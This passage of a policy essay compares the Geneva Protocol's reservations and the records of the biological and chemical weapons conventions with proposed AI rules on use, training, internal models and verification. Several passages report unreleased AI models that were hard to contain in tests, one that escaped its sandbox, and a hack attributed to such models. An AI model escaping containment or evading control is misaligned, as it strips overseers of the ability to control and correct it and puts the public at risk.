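The Soviet Union was one of the three governments that kept the BWC's official records. In the early 1970s, at about the time it signed the treaty, it set up Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made vaccines and other medical products. Biopreparat and military laboratories together employed tens of thousands of people and developed anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons.

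In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected the truth but had no right to inspect the plant. The BWC lets a party complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. Outsiders learned the size of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

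The Soviet programme is serious evidence against possession bans. The Protocol at least rested on the assumption that both sides would have weapons, while under the BWC the United States destroyed its stocks and the Soviet Union built larger ones. The American nuclear arsenal reduced the danger of this imbalance. The BWC also did little to reassure the Soviet side. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later recalled believing that the Americans were cheating too.

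BWC members tried to negotiate an inspection system in the 1990s, but in 2001 the United States rejected the draft. It argued that inspections would not catch cheats and could expose commercial and defence secrets. The American government has since accused Russia and North Korea of keeping offensive programmes, which both deny. No army is known to have used germ weapons on a large scale since 1975, but this is at most partly due to the BWC, because such use was already very rare before then.

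### The CWC's record

The CWC took effect on 29 April 1997. Each party had to declare its chemical weapons and the factories that made them, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sent inspectors to check the declarations and watch the destruction. Inspectors also visit civilian chemical plants. A party that suspects another of cheating can request a "challenge inspection" at short notice anywhere on its territory, but no party did so in the Convention's first 25 years.

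Eight countries declared a total of 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents. Russia destroyed the last of its declared stock in September 2017. The United States destroyed the world's last declared chemical weapon, a rocket filled with sarin, in Kentucky on 7 July 2023. The original deadline was 2007, later extended to 2012. Japan is still clearing old gas munitions that its army left in China, but the CWC treats these separately. Despite the delays, the CWC achieved much more than the Protocol did, because governments destroyed the declared weapons they had kept for retaliation and inspectors watched them do it.

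But states may not declare everything they have. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. It gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. International investigators later blamed its forces for a series of chlorine attacks and for a sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in April 2017 that killed more than 80 people. Syria had therefore either hidden some of its sarin programme or restarted it. Russia vetoed a renewal of the UN's joint investigation with the OPCW in 2017, and the OPCW's members did not suspend Syria's voting rights until 2021. After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, the OPCW said there might be more than 100 sites to check.

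Russia has been accused too. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence for the Salisbury attack, which came less than six months after the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed its declared stock. In May 2024 the United States said that Russian troops in Ukraine had used chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War, as well as tear gas. Dutch and German intelligence agencies said in July 2025 that such attacks had become widespread. By then Ukraine had counted more than 9,000 of them and attributed at least three deaths directly to the chemicals. The OPCW found CS, a type of tear gas, in samples that Ukraine had collected near the front in 2024, but it had no mandate to say who had used it. Russia denies the accusations and makes similar ones against Ukraine.

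Under the Protocol, Russia could have argued that tear gas was legal. The CWC settles that old dispute by allowing police to use tear gas but forbidding armies to use it "as a method of warfare". It also forbids Ukraine to retaliate with gas, even tear gas.

In May 2025 the United States accused the government of Sudan, a party to the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), of using chemical weapons in the country's civil war. Sudan denied it. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that membership of the CWC was nearly universal and that the "appalling use of chemical weapons has continued" (UN Information Service, 2025).

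These violations are serious, but none has come close in scale to Iraq's gas attacks on Iran. The comparison favours the CWC, although there have also been fewer large wars between states since 1997. Syria should count against the use-only ban as well as the possession ban. It had been a party to the Protocol since 1968, but the Protocol did not prevent the attack on Ghouta and arguably did not even apply to a civil war. The CWC did at least remove most of Syria's stockpile.

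### Withdrawing the reservations

Once a state had joined both conventions, it could not lawfully exercise the right to retaliate that it had reserved. SIPRI's *Annex A. Arms control and disarmament agreements* (2023) describes the reservations as incompatible with the conventions and gives this as the reason many states withdrew them.

According to the United Nations Treaty Series' *Protocol for the Prohibition of the Use in War* (1972), Ireland withdrew its reservations with effect from 10 February 1972. The BWC opened for signature two months later. Britain did not give up its claimed right to retaliate with germ weapons until 1991, sixteen years after it had promised in the BWC never to have any. It kept its claim to retaliate with gas until 2002. France withdrew its reservations in 1996, and Russia withdrew the Soviet Union's in 2001.

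The United Nations' *Measures to uphold the authority of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2004) lists three more withdrawals in late 2002. South Korea withdrew part of its reservation in September, Britain withdrew the rest of its own on 20 December, and Portugal followed three days later. The UN document clearly dates Portugal's withdrawal to 2002, though some accounts give 2014.

Withdrawals of reservations then stalled. In *The Geneva Protocol of 1925* (2013), an OPCW paper for a review of the CWC, Armenia, Belarus, Iran, Russia and South Africa called it "disappointing" that the most recent withdrawals were more than ten years old. They also argued that keeping a right to retaliate with gas contradicted the CWC. A 2016 United Nations note reported no withdrawals since December 2014.

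The UN General Assembly's *Measures to uphold the authority of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2024), a resolution of 2 December, again called on states to withdraw their reservations and asked the Secretary-General to report to the session that opened in September 2026. The vote was 181 to none with two abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2024* (2024). Far more states had reservations than abstained, so some of those that voted for the resolution must have had reservations of their own. They probably see little urgency in withdrawing reservations that the conventions already override.

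### Who still has a reservation?

NTI's page lists 23 states: Algeria, Angola, Bahrain, Bangladesh, Cambodia, China, Fiji, India, Iraq, Israel, Jordan, Kuwait, Libya, Nigeria, North Korea, Papua New Guinea, Serbia, Solomon Islands, South Korea, Syria, Thailand, the United States and Vietnam. NTI stopped updating the page in April 2026.

The list is only a rough guide. It includes Syria, whose 1968 statement about Israel does not reserve a right to retaliate. It also leaves out reservations that governments inherited and did not write themselves. SIPRI calls these "implicit" and treats them as still in force, which would add Jamaica and Lesotho to the list.

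The question has little practical importance for 20 of the 23 states, because they belong to both conventions. The United States, for example, still has its 1975 reservation allowing retaliation with gas, but the CWC forbids it to possess chemical weapons. The reservation could matter again if the United States left the CWC, since it would remain a party to the Protocol on its original terms. Syria belongs to the CWC, so it may not retaliate with gas either.

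Israel signed the CWC in 1993 but never ratified it, and it has not joined the BWC, so its 1969 reservation still determines its obligations to other states under the Protocol. North Korea belongs to the BWC but has not signed the CWC, so its reservation can still matter for gas. South Korea's defence ministry has estimated North Korea's chemical weapons stockpile at 2,500 to 5,000 tonnes. Egypt is also outside the CWC but is not on NTI's list.

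Any remaining limits on Israeli or North Korean retaliation would come from customary law. But almost all of the two countries' likely enemies now belong to the CWC, which bans them from keeping gas, so there should be little occasion to retaliate.

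## Bans on using AI and bans on developing it

The Protocol restricted only the use of gas, while the later conventions restricted gas from development onward. A rule on AI can apply at more points. Suppose a company trains a model that is very good at finding flaws in software. It keeps the model's weights (the file of numbers that training produces), and its engineers use the model to write code. Later it sells access to the public, and a customer uses the model to break into a hospital's computers. A law could forbid training the model, keeping the weights, using the model inside the company, releasing it to the public, or breaking into the hospital's computers. A ban on the break-in alone would leave the company free to do everything else.

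*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) examines five sets of security arrangements for lessons about AI, including the BWC and the CWC's inspection system. It mentions the Protocol only once, as a forerunner of the BWC and a ban on use alone. Any lesson for AI from the Protocol's reservations is therefore an inference from the history.

### Where existing rules and proposals apply

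The European Union's AI Act forbids anyone to sell, put into service or use an AI system for certain practices, such as scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment. It exempts systems that serve only military purposes, as well as research, testing and development before a system is sold or put into service, except for tests in real-world conditions. A laboratory may therefore build a social-scoring system as long as nobody deploys it, much as a party to the Protocol could fill gas shells.

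The Act applies somewhat earlier to the largest models. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model will take more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP, a computer's basic arithmetic steps) to train, and it may know this before training ends. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks, but the Act sets no upper limit on training.

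Governments have discussed autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, at UN meetings in Geneva since 2014. Their experts agreed in 2023 that an army must not use such a weapon if it is inherently indiscriminate or otherwise incapable of lawful use. That wording concerns use, although many states must already check whether a new weapon is lawful while they are developing it. Campaigners want a treaty that also bans development and production.

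Proposals to cap computing power apply to training. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reports suggested thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. Most of the proposals would require oversight above the threshold. Some would reserve larger models for a joint international laboratory, and one would forbid all training above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The paper itself recommends that public institutes audit large models during development and that governments be obliged to pause any that pose an unacceptable risk.

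Leading developers have already trained models above all these levels. A cap on new training would not make them delete any, and it might not restrict how people use existing models. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects that under such a treaty countries could still deploy systems at least as powerful as today's. Such a treaty would be nearly the reverse of the Protocol, which banned the use of gas and germ weapons in war but not their development.

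In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at almost all mental tasks. The signatories wanted the ban to last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely and the public strongly supported building it.

In November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed a series of limits instead. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues for continuing to build smarter AI but limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a developer would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. The proposal does not name a first threshold, an inspector or a penalty.

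Altman and Brockman suggest measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that Anthropic's models divide words into more pieces than OpenAI's, so their scores per piece are not comparable. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that the score does not account for reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code. A company could therefore stay below the limit while making its models much more capable.

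Fewer proposals deal with companies' internal use of AI. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes one from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wants legislation to include a speed limit on AI that improves itself.

| Rule or proposal | Status | Where it applies | What it leaves free |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU ban on certain practices | Law | Sale, putting into service and use | Research and development |
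| UN experts' 2023 wording on autonomous weapons | Agreed report, not a treaty | Use | Development and stockpiling |
| Caps on computing power | Proposals | Training | Most use of existing models |
| 2025 superintelligence statement | Public appeal | Development | Less capable AI |
| Altman and Brockman's limits | Proposal to other developers | Development past each threshold | Development below it |
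| Amodei's speed limit | Proposal for legislation | Using AI to build better AI | Other internal uses |

### Stronger models inside the company

A ban on release lets a developer keep any model it can build. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that both companies have unreleased models that are far more powerful than their public ones and have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Staff have debated whether to keep future models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all.

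Anthropic then paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes the step as a six-week delay that Amodei could extend in January.

This resembles the position of a state with a gas stockpile under the Protocol. The company refrains from an act but has everything it needs to perform it, and it can change its mind in a day. An unreleased model is also more useful than stored mustard gas, which produced nothing for its owner in peacetime, because the company can keep using the model internally. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and developers increasingly use AI to build its successors. A ban on release might therefore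 do little to slow a developer, and could even widen its lead over people who can use only public models.

Anthropic seems to accept part of this argument. A spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that in its October roadmap the company considered supplementing rules on dangerous deployment with rules on the speed of development.

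Outsiders also know little about what AI a company has developed internally. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well staff oversee its AI agents and how it divides its computing power. It also describes a plan to let in outside evaluators. Germany's mistaken belief that the Allies had nerve agents probably encouraged restraint, but a company that overestimates its rival's unreleased models may well speed up its own work.

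There is still a good case for use rules. They are easier to agree on, as the 1925 conference found when it gave up on trade controls and banned use within weeks. They also preserve more of AI's benefits. Finke notes that broad limits on development would sacrifice some of these, which is why most proposals treat the limits as temporary. And a use rule can be a step toward a wider ban, because governments are unlikely to give up a weapon while insisting on a right to use it first.

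The history supports this last argument only in part. The BWC came 47 years after the Protocol, and the CWC 68 years after. The United States also gave up germ weapons largely for practical reasons, so the norm against using them was at most one cause. Lawmakers are unlikely to have that much time with AI. Some researchers cited by Scholefield and colleagues want to revise computing thresholds every couple of months.

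Rules on use work best when the harm depends on what a system is used for. A social-scoring system harms nobody until someone scores people with it, so the EU loses little by exempting research on such systems. But a model that might escape from its developer could cause harm before anyone puts it to use, and a rule that covers only use would come too late to prevent that.

### Promises that depend on rivals

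Some AI developers have made promises with conditions that resemble a retaliation clause. OpenAI's April 2025 policy on dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

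Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar provision at the time. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones, on the grounds that Anthropic would then add little to the risk. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. OpenAI has also adopted new safety requirements since 2025.

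The retaliation clauses in the Protocol's reservations let a state ignore the ban only against its enemy, but a developer that uses one of these conditions to weaken its safeguards puts everyone at risk, including people who have nothing to do with its rival. The Hague Conventions are a closer parallel, because their rules could lapse for every country in a war at once.

The conditions are also unlikely to deter anyone. Retaliation with gas would have hurt the country that used gas first, but if OpenAI relaxes its safeguards because a rival has none, the rival loses at most some of its commercial advantage. Relaxing them mainly stops OpenAI from falling behind. If several companies have made similar promises, one reckless release could lead a second company to relax its safeguards, which would give a third a reason to do the same. OpenAI's conditions might slow this down, but each company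 would still decide for itself whether its conditions had been met, as governments did under the Protocol.

Companies have sometimes held back without waiting for their rivals to do the same. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that OpenAI paused frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, a closed environment for testing. OpenAI paused again in September, "at a real competitive cost" by its own account. It says that shared rules would keep cautious companies from being left behind. But these pauses were short, as is Anthropic's planned delay, so they are weak evidence of what either company would do if a rival kept going for a year.

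### Reservations, withdrawal and relaxing the limits

A treaty on AI could deal with the same worry in several ways. A state could make a reservation on joining, so that its duties differed from other parties' from the start. It could join on equal terms with a right to withdraw later. Or the parties could agree on conditions for relaxing the limits for everyone. Finke counts these conditions as "reservation provisions", but uses that term for any later change to a treaty, whereas states made their reservations to the Protocol when they joined it.

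Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China have signed a treaty capping computing power, and proposes that it last five years. During that time a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the treaty by two years or end it. In extraordinary circumstances a state could withdraw on four months' notice.

A typical reason to withdraw would be that a country outside the treaty, once far behind, has acquired enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and started building a data centre. Those chips would put it roughly level with the leading parties. The fastest a frontier data centre has been built is about four months, so a party that gave notice of withdrawal at once should have time to stay ahead.

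The parties-only clause dealt with a similar problem, an outsider with no obligations, but left the parties' duties to one another intact. A state that left Finke's treaty because of an outsider would be free of its duties to everyone. This is hard to avoid, because a country can't limit the size of its training runs with respect to France but not North Korea.

For the same reason, retaliation clauses would damage a computing treaty more than they damaged the Protocol. A single breach could immediately release every state that had reserved the right to respond from the cap, and their larger training runs would end it for everyone. A notice period at least gives the other parties four months to bring the outsider into the treaty or persuade the departing state to stay.

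The record of arms treaties suggests that states will usually join without such conditions if they have a right to leave. Germany and Italy joined even the Protocol without reservations, and the CWC, which allows none to its articles, has 193 members. Finke argues that states want a right to leave because their view of AI may change quickly, and that a treaty without one is more likely to be broken. No state has used the BWC's withdrawal clause, according to Finke, but the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and North Korea announced its departure from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty the next year. Finke would omit even the right to withdraw if no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up.

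### Accidents and deterrence

Stored gas could kill by accident, as at Bari, but gas did most of its harm when someone chose to use it. An AI model can do harm before its developer releases it. Besides the sandbox escape in August, Mills attributes several of the industry's most shocking safety incidents to unreleased models, including a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A ban on release would not have prevented these incidents. In this respect, the argument for controlling development is stronger for AI than it was for gas.

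Deterrence also requires someone who is deciding whether to attack and fears the response. An engineer who sets up a test badly isn't deciding whether to attack. Threats against the company or country that built a model might not deter the model once it is outside human control. Building an equally dangerous model in response would only add another source of accidents. Threats could still restrain a government considering an attack with AI, if the victim could tell who was responsible.

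### What could inspectors check?

OPCW inspectors could watch workers destroy a gas shell and know that it was gone. But a developer could delete a model in front of inspectors and keep a copy elsewhere, and a thief needs only one copy. In this respect AI is closer to germ weapons than to gas. AI use is also harder to detect. Gas leaves injuries that doctors can examine, but the victim of a fraud or cyberattack may never learn that the attacker used AI.

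Large training runs are easier to find, because they need large numbers of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. Scholefield and colleagues suggest looking for them with customs records, reports from cloud computing companies, satellite and infrared images, data on power consumption and inspections. With gas in 1925, by contrast, attacks were usually obvious but factories were hard to police.

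This advantage may shrink as better algorithms let developers train equally capable models with less computing power. Researchers also disagree about whether a threshold should count computing power used after initial training.

The general purpose criterion works well enough for a water company's chlorine but would be difficult to apply to a general-purpose AI model, because the same copy can help one person design a vaccine and another plan a cyberattack. Testing for dangerous capabilities is only a partial substitute. Scholefield and colleagues cite Luca Righetti's point that a model able to answer questions about biology cannot necessarily help a non-expert make a bioweapon. Limits based on computing power or test scores will therefore restrict some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones.

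Wasil and colleagues conclude that an AI treaty would need strong verification, and contrast the OPCW's powers with the BWC's lack of inspections. The Soviet germ programme supports their conclusion. But they overstate the importance of challenge inspections when they call them crucial to the OPCW's effectiveness, since these went unused for decades and routine inspections probably contributed more.

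Inspecting AI would also expose more valuable secrets. Wasil and colleagues expect that checking compliance may require access to data centres and code, while governments will want to protect the weights of dangerous models and details of some algorithms. Chips that report unauthorised activity without revealing everything else could help, but Scholefield and colleagues think this needs more research, and countries might have to modify or replace the chips they already have.
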